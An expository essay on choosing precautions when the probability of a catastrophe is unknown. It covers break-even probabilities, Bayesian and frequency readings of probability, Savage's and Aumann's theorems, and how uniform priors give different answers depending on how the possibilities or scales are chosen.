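# Expected-loss decisions when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

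## The decision problem and its terms

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its standard method for dealing with dangers is to multiply the loss from each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the smallest total. This method requires probabilities, but for some catastrophes there is too little evidence to arrive at one that everyone would accept. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over what to do in that case.

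Suppose two officials must decide whether their government should pay for a precaution against some catastrophe. They agree on the loss the catastrophe would cause and the cost of preventing it, but one puts its probability at 0.1% and the other at 5%. Nothing of the kind has happened before, and the record is compatible with both numbers. One school of thought holds that the officials should settle on a probability anyway, often by using a *uniform prior*, which spreads belief evenly over the possibilities, and act on the result. Another school, which goes back to the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, holds that some probabilities cannot be calculated and that any number given for them is arbitrary.

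### Loss and expected loss

A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is. It depends on both the act and how the world turns out. Carrying an umbrella is a small nuisance in any weather, with a loss of, say, 1 unit. Leaving it at home has no loss on a dry day but means a soaking on a wet one, with a loss of, say, 10 units. The *expected loss* of an act is the loss of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes. If the probability of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, compared with 1 unit for carrying it, so carrying it is the better choice.

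Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) set out the same procedure in general form in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, as groundwork for discussing the predictions of machine-learning models. The chooser does not know the true state of the world, so she cannot minimise the loss itself. Instead, she averages the loss over the possible states, using her own beliefs as weights, and chooses the act with the lowest average. They stress that this act is optimal only relative to those beliefs. If the beliefs fit the world badly, it may be a bad act by any outside standard, and the calculation would not reveal this.

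An expected loss measured in money can understate how bad a risk is. A householder with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a house worth 300,000 has an expected loss of 300, but she may sensibly pay 400 for insurance because ruin would be worse for her than the monetary loss reflects. Governments can usually absorb a loss that would bankrupt a family. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, give this as the reason government agencies normally use plain expected values, with no extra weight for risk aversion. In the example that follows, the units already reflect how bad each outcome is overall, so a loss of 1,000 is fifty times as bad as a loss of 20.

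### The break-even probability

Suppose the officials' precaution costs 20 units and removes the risk entirely, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Both figures refer to the same period, during which the catastrophe happens once or not at all. If the government pays for the precaution, it loses 20 units for certain. Otherwise, its expected loss is 1,000 units times the probability of the catastrophe. The two losses are equal when the probability is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is the *break-even probability*, at which a precaution costs as much as the expected loss it removes.

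| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected loss without the precaution | Loss with the precaution | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 20 | Do not pay |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | Do not pay |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | Pay |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | Pay |

The two officials disagree about the precaution even though both have done the arithmetic correctly. The official who believes the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% values the precaution at 1 unit, a twentieth of its 20-unit cost. Her colleague, who believes the probability is 5%, values it at 50 units.

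Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk. An article by Mueller and Stewart in the online magazine Slate uses the example of a dangerous curve in a road. The analyst estimates the yearly probability of an accident, the cost of an accident, and the fraction by which a proposed measure would reduce either one (warning signs make a crash less likely, and a barrier makes it less harmful). She multiplies the three estimates and compares the product with the price of the measure. If the yearly probability is 20%, a crash costs 500,000, and signs would halve the probability, the signs are worth up to 0.2 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 a year.

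The general formula follows in two steps. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of the precaution and *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and still carries the remaining risk, for a total of *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The precaution is worth its price when the second total is smaller than the first, which reduces to *rpL* > *C*, and the break-even probability is therefore

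*p* = *C*/(*rL*).

In the running example, *r* is 1 and the formula gives a break-even probability of 2%. If the precaution removed only half the risk, this would double to 4%, and the officials' estimates would still fall on opposite sides of it. If the precaution removed only a quarter, the break-even probability would be 8%, and both officials would refuse to pay, although they would still disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

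An analyst can estimate the probability of road accidents from the record, but terrorist attacks on the scale of September 2001 are too rare for that. The analyst can instead use the formula to calculate a break-even probability, above which a measure would justify its cost. Stewart and Mueller did this for three measures meant to stop hijackers from seizing an American airliner and crashing it into a target. A secondary barrier, which protects the flight deck while the cockpit door is open, would pay for itself if the yearly probability of an attack that would otherwise succeed exceeded 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. For arming pilots and crew, the probability would have to exceed 2%. The air marshal service, at $1.2 billion a year, would pay for itself only if there were more than two such attacks every year. The last figure is a rate, which makes sense for attacks because several can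 occur in a year. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, a break-even point above 100% would mean that no probability could justify the expense.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, used the method on a proposed rule about the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. The White House budget office wanted a comparison of costs and benefits, but the available data and methods could not support an estimate of the benefits. A break-even figure replaces the question "how likely is an attack?" with "is an attack more likely than this?", without supplying the missing estimate. The new question is easier to answer only in some cases. Stewart and Mueller leave it to the decision-maker, with advice from experts, and it is the question on which the two officials disagree.

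### Three readings of probability

"The probability is 5%" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes physical probabilities, degrees of confidence and relations of evidential support. Mostly the same mathematical rules apply to all three. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules constrain how a person's probabilities fit together but, except for certainties and impossibilities, don't determine which number to start from.

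The best-known physical reading is the *frequency* reading, which defines a probability as the proportion of cases in which something happens. If 30 of the last 1,000 trains on a line broke down, the probability of a breakdown on that line is 3%. This reading suits insurers and railway managers, but it is harder to apply to events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 1 or 0, even if the coin is fair. The frequency also depends on which cases are counted, so a man's chance of living to 80 differs according to whether an actuary compares him with other men, non-smokers or professors. A catastrophe without precedent has an observed frequency of zero, but very few people would conclude that the danger is zero. Some frequentists appeal instead to the proportion that *would* emerge in an endless series of trials, but nobody can observe that series.

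On the *degree-of-belief* reading, a probability measures how confident a particular person is. The traditional test is a bet. Someone who would buy or sell, at 30 cents, a ticket that pays one euro if it rains tomorrow has a degree of belief of 30% in rain. This works for one-off events as well as repeated ones, since a person can bet on anything. Two people can also have very different degrees of belief without either of them breaking a rule. The encyclopedia notes that a person may have no single fair price, which becomes important when evidence is thin. She might buy the ticket at 10 cents, sell it at 50, and decline to trade at any price in between.

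The *logical* reading takes a probability to be the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. When a geologist says that, given the seismological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade, she means that the data support this prediction, and she would think a resident who dismissed it was mistaken. Keynes defended a view of this kind. The philosopher Frank Ramsey replied that he could not perceive the supposed relations between evidence and claim, and that other people disagreed about them.

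Whether the officials contradict each other depends on what they mean by probability. If they mean frequencies, both are making claims about a series of cases that nobody has seen. If they mean degrees of belief, 0.1% and 5% are facts about two people and don't contradict each other, although the government still has to choose between its two options. If they mean evidential support, at most one of them is right, and the evidence may not support any exact number.

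### Prior and posterior

Degrees of belief change as evidence comes in. A *prior* is a probability distribution before a body of evidence is taken into account, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The usual rule for updating the prior is conditioning, which sets the new probability of a claim to the old probability of the claim and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence.

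A coin from a joke shop is either fair or two-headed. A customer who thinks the two equally likely has a prior of 1/2 for the two-headed coin. She tosses it once and it lands heads. Before the toss, the probability that the coin was two-headed and would land heads was 1/2, and the total probability of heads was 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Her posterior is therefore (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A second customer, who thinks joke shops stock mostly ordinary coins, starts with a prior of 1/10, sees the same toss and arrives at 2/11, or about 18%. Both have applied the rule correctly. They can keep tossing the coin to test their views, and a single tail would prove it fair. The officials cannot rerun their catastrophe, so their conclusions depend heavily on their priors. The terms "prior" and "posterior" are also relative to a particular piece of evidence, so today's posterior is the prior for tomorrow's evidence.

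### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished between "risk" and "uncertainty", which everyday English uses more or less interchangeably. He used *risk* for situations in which the outcomes and their probabilities are known or measurable. In fire insurance, the standard example, an insurer can't tell which houses will burn but can estimate fairly well how many will. Knight observed that when an insurer covers enough houses, its losses become a fixed cost like any other.

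*Knightian uncertainty* is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them. A firm about to build a factory for a product that nobody has ever sold faces this uncertainty. The firm knows that the product will sell well, sell badly or not sell at all, but it has no similar launches from which to estimate how likely each outcome is. Knight gave the uniqueness of such situations as the usual reason why their probabilities cannot be measured.

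In a state of *ignorance*, even the list is incomplete. The companies that introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could not have assigned a probability to ozone layer damage, because nobody had thought of it. Knight also remarked that some occurrences are so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment.

*Deep uncertainty* is a later and broader term that also covers disagreement between people. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, uses it when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions with consequences, the probabilities to put into it, or which consequences count and how much. A coastal city planning a sea wall for the end of the century may face all three problems. Its engineers favour different models of the ice sheets, its forecasters assign different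 probabilities to the same rise in sea level, and its residents disagree about how much losing a wetland matters compared with flooding a shopping district. The two officials face a narrower problem, since they agree about everything except the probability.

### Bounded uncertainty and the running example

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for a case between Knight's two categories, in which the evidence confines the probability to a range, such as 1% to 10%, but gives no reason to favour any part of it. Uncertainty is unbounded, or "pure", when the evidence does not exclude any probability between 0 and 100%. These cases differ by degree. A range from 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is hardly better than no range. The bounds also need evidence, so an official who admits that she cannot justify an estimate of 2% should expect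 someone to ask how she justifies a ceiling of 10%.

Bounds on the probability of catastrophe can settle the choice even if nothing is known about where the probability lies between them. In the running example, the break-even probability is 2%. If the evidence confined the probability to between 3% and 10%, both officials would vote to pay, even if they disagreed about its value within that range. If the evidence confined it to between 0.01% and 1%, both would vote against paying. A very low or very high price for the precaution can also settle the choice. If the price were 0.05 units instead of 20, the break-even probability would be 0.005%, and paying would be better even for someone who thought the probability of catastrophe was 0.01%. If the price were 150 units, the break-even probability would be 15%, and not paying would be better for anyone who took 10% as the upper limit.

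The dispute matters when the break-even probability falls inside the range the evidence allows. In the running example, suppose that range is 0.01% to 10%. The expected loss without the precaution is then between 0.1 and 100 units, and the precaution costs 20 units. With the same evidence, one official could pick a probability below the break-even point and leave the government unprotected, while another could pick one above it and pay for the precaution.

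## The case for acting on a single probability

Bayesians hold that a person should assign a probability to everything she is uncertain about, including events without precedent, and revise it by conditioning on new evidence. An official whose evidence allows a probability of catastrophe anywhere from 0.01% to 10% should therefore choose the number that best expresses her own belief and act on it. Bayesians argue that someone without such numbers is liable to make choices that she herself would regard as mistakes. This argument does not require the number to be a fact about the catastrophe.

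### A bet that loses whatever happens

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by the bets a person would accept, and Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on the same idea in *La prévision* (1937). Suppose a woman who lives below a dam names her fair prices, at which she will either buy or sell, for three tickets. Each ticket pays 100 euros if the dam fails during a given period. She prices the January to June ticket at 2 euros, the July to December ticket at 3 euros, and the full-year ticket at 8 euros. The dam can fail only once. A bookmaker sells her the full-year ticket for 8 euros and buys the two half-year tickets from her for a total of 5 euros.

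| What happens | She receives on the full-year ticket | She pays out on the half-year tickets | Cost of the tickets, less what she sold | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam fails, January to June | 100 | 100 | 3 | −3 |
| Dam fails, July to December | 100 | 100 | 3 | −3 |
| Dam does not fail | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The woman could have avoided it by pricing the full-year ticket at 5 euros, as the addition rule for probabilities requires. Anyone whose prices break the basic rules of probability is open to a similar trap. Obeying the rules prevents it, because each bet then has an expected gain of zero by the bettor's own estimate. Any package of the bets also has an expected gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every case. Prices that cannot be exploited in this way are called *coherent*.

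The argument assumes that a fair price measures a belief, that someone who finds several bets fair should find the package fair, and that accepting a certain loss is irrational. It also assumes that the woman has a single fair price for every ticket, which she may not. Suppose she would buy the full-year ticket at 2 euros and sell it at 10, would buy either half-year ticket at 1 euro and sell it at 5, and would refuse to trade at prices in between. No combination of trades at those prices guarantees her a loss, yet she has no single probability for the dam's failure. So the betting argument shows that exact degrees of belief should fit the rules of probability, but not that she must have an exact degree of belief about everything.

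De Finetti valued bets because they do not require repetition. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that he doubted any event is strictly repeatable, since nobody knows all the conditions under which it occurred. Ramsey came to rely less on the psychology of belief. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

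### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem about preferences. According to *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (Zappia, 2022), it occurred to him during a 1949 lecture at the Cowles Commission, an economic research centre in Chicago. He studied de Finetti's paper while preparing his next talk and published the full theory in 1954.

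Savage began with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Building a sea wall, for example, has one outcome if the sea rises and another if it doesn't. He then laid down axioms for a person's preferences among acts. *Completeness* requires that, for any two acts, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The *sure-thing principle* requires her to ignore any state in which the acts have the same outcome. If two flood policies both pay nothing in a dry year, a householder should choose between them by what they pay in a wet one. If the insurer adds the same dry-year bonus to both, her choice should not change. The remaining axioms are more technical.

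Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she assigned a single probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, then picked the act with the highest expected utility (or the lowest expected loss, if outcomes are measured as losses). He derived the probabilities from her preferences rather than assuming them. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, ranks the theorem among the most remarkable mathematical results in the social sciences, although he rejects the conclusion economists usually draw from it.

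It may seem odd that preferences without any numbers in them can produce a probability. A later version of the theorem, by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, makes this easier to see because it lets people compare uncertain events with games of chance. Suppose an official would rather win a prize if the catastrophe happens than if a fair coin lands heads six times running, which has a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. She would rather bet on five heads running, at 1/32 or about 3.1%, than on the catastrophe. Her probability lies between the two, and comparisons with more elaborate coin games can narrow the gap as far as anyone likes. Completeness guarantees that she always has an answer, so the process never gets stuck at a range. (The prize must be worth as much to her after the catastrophe as without it, which is hard to arrange for very large catastrophes.)

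The theorem puts almost no limit on which probabilities a decision maker starts with. Gilboa imagines a jury that takes its prior for a defendant's guilt from his mother, who puts it at zero. Conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence would lead the jury to convict him, yet the jurors could remain coherent throughout.

The economist Milton Friedman used Savage's work to dismiss Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Radical uncertainty*, published by the European finance forum SUERF, quotes him as calling the distinction invalid because "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". On this view, an economist can work out from an official's choices what probability she is acting on, even if she says she has no idea how likely the catastrophe is.

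Friedman's claim that people act as if they assign probabilities to events is doubtful, since Daniel Ellsberg found that thoughtful people sometimes violate the sure-thing principle deliberately. Even if Friedman was right about behaviour, that does not answer Knight's question, which was whether anyone has grounds for a number. An observer could perhaps fit probabilities to a dog's choices about which noises to run from, but this would not show that the dog had grounds for those probabilities.

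### Refusing to name a number

The practical argument for a single probability does not depend on axioms. In the running example, the break-even probability is 2%. A government that pays acts as if the probability were above 2%, and one that declines acts as if it were below, whatever its officials say about numbers. Waiting for more evidence does not avoid the choice, and Gilboa gives the standard reply that waiting is also an act with consequences and belongs on the list of options. Since the government will act as if the probability were above or below 2% in any case, the Bayesian advises it to decide deliberately which it believes.

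This is a good argument for thinking about the break-even point, but a single decision reveals very little. Someone who refuses to pay might put the probability at 1.9% or at one in a million, or might have used a rule that involves no probability.

The argument is stronger when there are several decisions. Suppose the government refuses the precaution at 20 units and a month later, having learned nothing new, buys an equally effective one for 40. Refusing makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%, and buying only if it is above 4%. The government also pays twice as much as it would have a month earlier for the same protection. Acting on one probability throughout would have prevented this. A fixed price ceiling would have prevented it too, but in this example a government that will pay at most 30 units for full protection is acting as if the probability were 3%.

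### When only the mean matters

An official who settles on 5% may be far from sure of it. A Bayesian can represent this doubt by treating the probability *p* as an unknown quantity with a distribution of its own. If the official knew *p*, her expected loss without the precaution would be *pL*. As she doesn't know it, she averages *pL* over her distribution. When the loss *L* is fixed, it comes outside the average:

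E[*pL*] = *L* × E[*p*].

The choice depends only on the mean of *p*, written E[*p*], and not on how widely the distribution is spread. An official who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5% has a mean of 2.55% and an expected loss of 25.5 units, so she should pay 20 units for the precaution. Someone certain that the probability was 2.55% should do the same.

This makes the method look decisive even when the evidence is useless. With a uniform prior over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, the mean is 1/2 and the expected loss is 500 units. An official who claims to know nothing about the probability should therefore pay up to 500 units for the precaution, the same as if she knew the probability was 1/2.

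The result holds for a single choice with a fixed loss, made without a chance to learn more about *p* first. It fails when the danger recurs. Suppose the catastrophe has the same unknown probability *p* in each period. For a given *p*, the chance of getting through ten periods without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. If the official knows that *p* is 1/2, this is 1/1,024. If she has a uniform prior, she must average (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> over all values from 0 to 1, and the answer is

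∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> d*p* = 1/11.

Her chance of surviving ten periods is 93 times as high as in the coin-toss case, even though her chance of surviving a single period is the same in both. The difference arises because the uniform prior allows low values of *p*, which certainty that *p* is 1/2 rules out. If *p* is 5%, for example, the chance of surviving ten periods is about 60%. High values of *p* barely lower the average, because surviving ten periods is already very unlikely when *p* is 1/2.

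| Periods | Chance of survival, uniform prior | Chance of survival, *p* certainly 1/2 | Known *p* that would match the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 42% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 21% |
| 100 | 1/101 | less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 4.5% |

The effect is also large for less extreme beliefs. If the official who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5% treats these as yearly probabilities, her probability of a century without catastrophe is about 46%. Replacing her distribution with its mean of 2.55% a year would lower that figure to about 8%.

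None of this refutes Bayesianism. A Bayesian who uses the whole distribution still has one probability for any event, such as 10/11 for a catastrophe within ten periods. She would be mistaken to summarise her beliefs as a yearly figure and then compound it.

The shortcut also fails if the size of the loss depends on *p*. Suppose the official considers two cases equally likely. In one, the probability is 0.1% and the loss is 100 units; in the other, the probability is 5% and the loss is 1,900 units. Multiplying the mean probability of 2.55% by the mean loss of 1,000 gives 25.5 units. But the expected losses in the two cases are 0.1 and 95 units, so the true expected loss is their average, 47.55 units. If she used the shortcut, she would refuse a precaution priced at 30 units even though it is worth buying.

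### Doubts about completeness

Gilboa denies that rationality requires a person to assign a probability to everything. He calls a decision irrational for someone if she would be embarrassed by an analysis of it that she could have done herself at the time. For example, most people are embarrassed to learn that they changed their minds because someone reworded a question, but hardly anyone is embarrassed at failing to play perfect chess.

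Gilboa then calls a decision objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Not smoking is objectively rational for someone whose only aim is a long life. The health effects of mobile phones were still in dispute when he was writing, so using one and avoiding one were both only subjectively rational.

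A probability based on thin evidence is at best subjectively rational. If one person says 0.6 and another says 0.4, and neither can persuade the other, nobody can prove that 0.6 is wrong. But Gilboa thinks the person who says 0.6 may wonder whether she is comfortable with an estimate she can't justify. One of his examples is a poster for a campus talk on "Arbodytes and Cyclophines". To count as a Bayesian, a passer-by who has never seen either word must have a probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. She can give one, but may well find that more embarrassing than saying she has no idea. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) go further and argue that admitting a lack of information can be more rational than acting on an arbitrary prior. They see rationality as a compromise between coherence and justification.

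Among Savage's axioms, completeness is the most open to this objection. An official who cannot rank paying and not paying, because her evidence allows probabilities on both sides of 2%, has made no obvious mistake, whereas someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will usually want to change her mind once she notices the cycle. The official may still be forming a preference. Completeness also requires her to rank far more than the available options. Suppose the two acts are paying and not paying, the two outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and a state of the world specifies the outcome of each act. There are then four states. Savage's acts are all the ways of assigning outcomes to states, so the official must rank sixteen acts, only two of which are available. Gilboa points out that nobody could observe most of these preferences, which weakens the case for requiring them.

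The social theorist Jon Elster made a related objection in 1983, that people can always be made to give a probability, but this does not make it rational to use. A political scientist pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 would probably come up with a figure, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

Bayesians can reply that Elster's example is persuasive because no decision depends on the answer. If a government had to choose today between two treaties lasting a thousand years, and the better choice depended on whether Norway would stay democratic, it would have to choose even if it refused to estimate the probability. An explicit number would at least let critics see the basis for the choice. Despite his complaint, Gilboa concedes that people have to make decisions whether or not they can justify them. He presents the Bayesian method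 as one way of going beyond the evidence, with demanding axioms and an arbitrary prior. He notes that other methods have weaker axioms but need fewer arbitrary choices, though he does not claim that everyone should prefer them.

Bayesians also say that the prior matters less as data accumulate. Gilboa accepts this for coin tosses, provided the prior is open-minded enough, but there may never be enough data on an unprecedented catastrophe. Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, argue that practical problems rarely supply enough information to determine a prior, so the analyst has to make up at least part of it. They maintain that a Bayesian will then accept some gambles that look good on the data in hand but systematically lose money. Coherence would not prevent this, because the betting argument rules out only losses that are certain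 in every possible state.

It also matters on whose behalf someone is deciding. Gilboa describes a juror who votes to acquit a man of murder because the prosecution has not proved its case, then goes home and forbids his daughter to go on a date with the defendant. The juror's choices are consistent, because only in court does he set aside hunches that he cannot justify to others. An official spending public money has to act, as the father does, but she also owes an explanation to people who do not share her hunches.

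### Two coherent people

The two officials in the running example, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 5%, can both satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An outsider could pay the first official 1 unit for a ticket that pays 1,000 if the catastrophe happens, then sell it to the second for 50. Whether or not it happens, the outsider gains 49 units and the officials together lose 49, though neither has accepted a bet she considers unfair. If the government pools their accounts, it has a reason to use one probability for both. But any shared probability would prevent the loss, so avoiding it gives no reason to choose one number over another.

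Evidence that both officials accept may not bring them to the same decision either. Suppose they receive a warning that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After conditioning on it, the first official moves from 0.1% to 0.2% and the second from 5% to 9.5%, so they still disagree about the precaution. The first official would need evidence about twenty times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to reach the 2% break-even point. The same evidence would raise the second official's probability to about 52%.

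A famous theorem seems to forbid such disagreements. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. In Aumann's example, two people have a uniform prior over the unknown bias of a coin, and each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

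The proof starts with all the states of the world compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides these states into groups, and her posterior is the same in every group, so it is also the probability of the event over all the states together. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since they share a prior, both posteriors are the probability of the same event over the same states, so they must be equal.

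That last step fails when the two priors differ. The officials disagree because they started from different probabilities, and neither has private information to reveal. Aumann himself remarked that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences in their priors are "innate". *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates it by conditioning.

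The economist John Harsanyi defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, although he allowed that each may suspect the other of bias. If Harsanyi was right, at least one of the two officials is being unreasonable, but we can't tell which from his principle alone. We would also need a way to derive one particular prior from the shared information, however little there is.

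## The uniform prior and why its answers vary

Harsanyi's principle requires a way to get from shared information to a single prior. The oldest proposal is to assign equal probability to possibilities that the information does not distinguish. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, traces the idea to a 1678 memorandum in which Leibniz claimed that metaphysics could prove it. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli introduced it as a working rule, and Pierre-Simon Laplace built it into his definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. Laplace called cases "equally possible" when we are equally uncertain about them. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), found the traditional name, the principle of non-sufficient reason, clumsy and renamed it the *principle of indifference*.

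Under Keynes's principle of indifference, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, each has the same probability relative to what we know. If exactly one of *n* alternatives is true, each gets probability 1/*n*. If the unknown is a quantity that could lie anywhere in a range, intervals of equal length get equal probability, which is the uniform prior.

Daniel Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, used the principle in an essay that shared a prize from the Paris Academy of Sciences in the 1730s. The orbits of the six known planets all lie within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, although they could have been tilted by up to 90 degrees. Bernoulli treated every tilt as equally likely, so each orbit had a 1 in 12 chance of lying that close to the plane. He also treated the orbits as independent, so the chance for all six was (1/12)<sup>6</sup>, or about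 1 in 3 million. He concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance.

### The case for equal probabilities

The philosopher of science John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, regards the principle as close to a platitude, because beliefs should rest on reasons and so should differ only where the reasons do. Suppose one of three sealed boxes contains a letter, and a woman gives the box labelled A a probability of 60% although she knows nothing that sets it apart. Someone could swap the labels without changing her evidence, and her 60% would then attach to a different box. Only equal probabilities stay the same under every swap. Unequal ones are more arbitrary because they favour a box for no reason.

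The principle has also made correct predictions. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines will cross one of them. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. People have run the experiment several times, and van Fraassen reports excellent agreement with the prediction. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) writes that physicists guided by the principle have correctly predicted the viscosity of gases, and that rejecting it without a replacement would mean giving up some of their best results.

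These successes are weaker evidence for the officials than they seem. As Norton points out, the physical symmetry of a die is a more reliable guide to its behaviour than our ignorance of how it will land. A loaded die is still biased when the players don't know it is loaded. Physical features also spread needles and gas molecules out evenly, but nobody has found a process that draws the probability of a catastrophe from a uniform distribution.

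### How the possibilities are listed

An official has to list the possibilities before she can treat them alike. If her list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe gets a probability of 1/2. If it is "extinction", "lesser disaster" and "neither", extinction gets 1/3, and the probability of some kind of catastrophe rises to 2/3. Adding harmless outcomes to the list lowers the probability. With one catastrophe and ninety-nine harmless outcomes, the probability of catastrophe is 1%, below the 2% break-even point in the running example. On an internet forum, one commenter argued that ignorance about advanced AI implies a 50% chance of doom. Another replied that the answer depends on the outcome space, since a uniform prior over the number of people left alive makes extinction almost impossible.

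Keynes showed that such lists can lead to contradictions. Someone with no information about the colour of a book could give "this book is red" a probability of 1/2, because it is either red or not. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so three incompatible possibilities have a total probability of 3/2. In another example, we don't know which country a man comes from, or the size or population of any country. The same reasoning makes him equally likely to come from Great Britain, Ireland or France, so he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But it also makes him equally likely to come from the British Isles or France.

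The list also affects how much anyone can learn from experience. In an example Keynes took from the German scholar Johannes von Kries, someone deals one card face down from each of two packs, then turns one over and finds that it is black. If the four arrangements of red and black are equally likely, the chance that the other card is also black is 1/2, and the first card gives no information about the second. If the three possible *numbers* of black cards (none, one or two) are equally likely, the chance is 2/3, because a pair of black cards is twice as likely as a mixed pair to show a black card.

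The same choice arises with a danger that can recur, such as a flood. An official who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of flood years and dry years must keep the chance of a flood next year at 1/2, even after a thousand dry years. If she instead gives equal probability to every possible number of flood years, as Laplace's rule of succession assumes, a dry record lowers her estimate. She could describe either prior as treating all the possibilities alike.

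### The choice of scale

Quantities cause similar trouble, because there is usually more than one way to measure them. In van Fraassen's example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about their size. If we spread belief evenly over edge length, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so spreading belief evenly over area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so spreading belief evenly over volume gives 1/8. Doubling the edge multiplies the volume by eight, so equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume, and a prior that is uniform over length cannot also be uniform over volume.

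Keynes thought the problem came from reading too much into our methods of measurement. Density and volume per gram describe the same property of a substance, and either can be used to rank substances. But the numbers are a convention, and the gap between 1 and 2 on one scale need not correspond to an equal gap on the other. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that the principle of indifference gives equal probability to alternatives that are similar in a certain respect, and that the hard part is explaining which respect counts.

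The probability of a catastrophe can be measured over different periods, such as a year or a century, and the answer depends on which period's probability is given the uniform prior. If a catastrophe has the same unknown probability *p* every year, a uniform prior over *p* gives a 1/101 chance of surviving a century, as calculated earlier. The mean probability of catastrophe within the century is therefore 100/101, or about 99%. With a uniform prior over the probability for the whole century, the mean is 50%.

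The calculation also works in the other direction. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a century, so that the chance of surviving one year is *s*<sup>1/100</sup>. If *s* is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of *s*<sup>1/100</sup> is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *s*<sup>1/100</sup> d*s* = 100/101,

and the mean probability of catastrophe in a single year is 1/101, or slightly under 1%. The table repeats the calculation for other periods. Its last column assumes that the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and gives the expected loss for one year.

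| Period whose probability gets the uniform prior | Mean probability for one year | Mean probability for a century | Expected loss for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 92% | 99.9% | 923 |
| Year | 50% | 99% | 500 |
| Decade | 9.1% | 91% | 91 |
| Century | 0.99% | 50% | 9.9 |
| Millennium | 0.10% | 9.1% | 1.0 |

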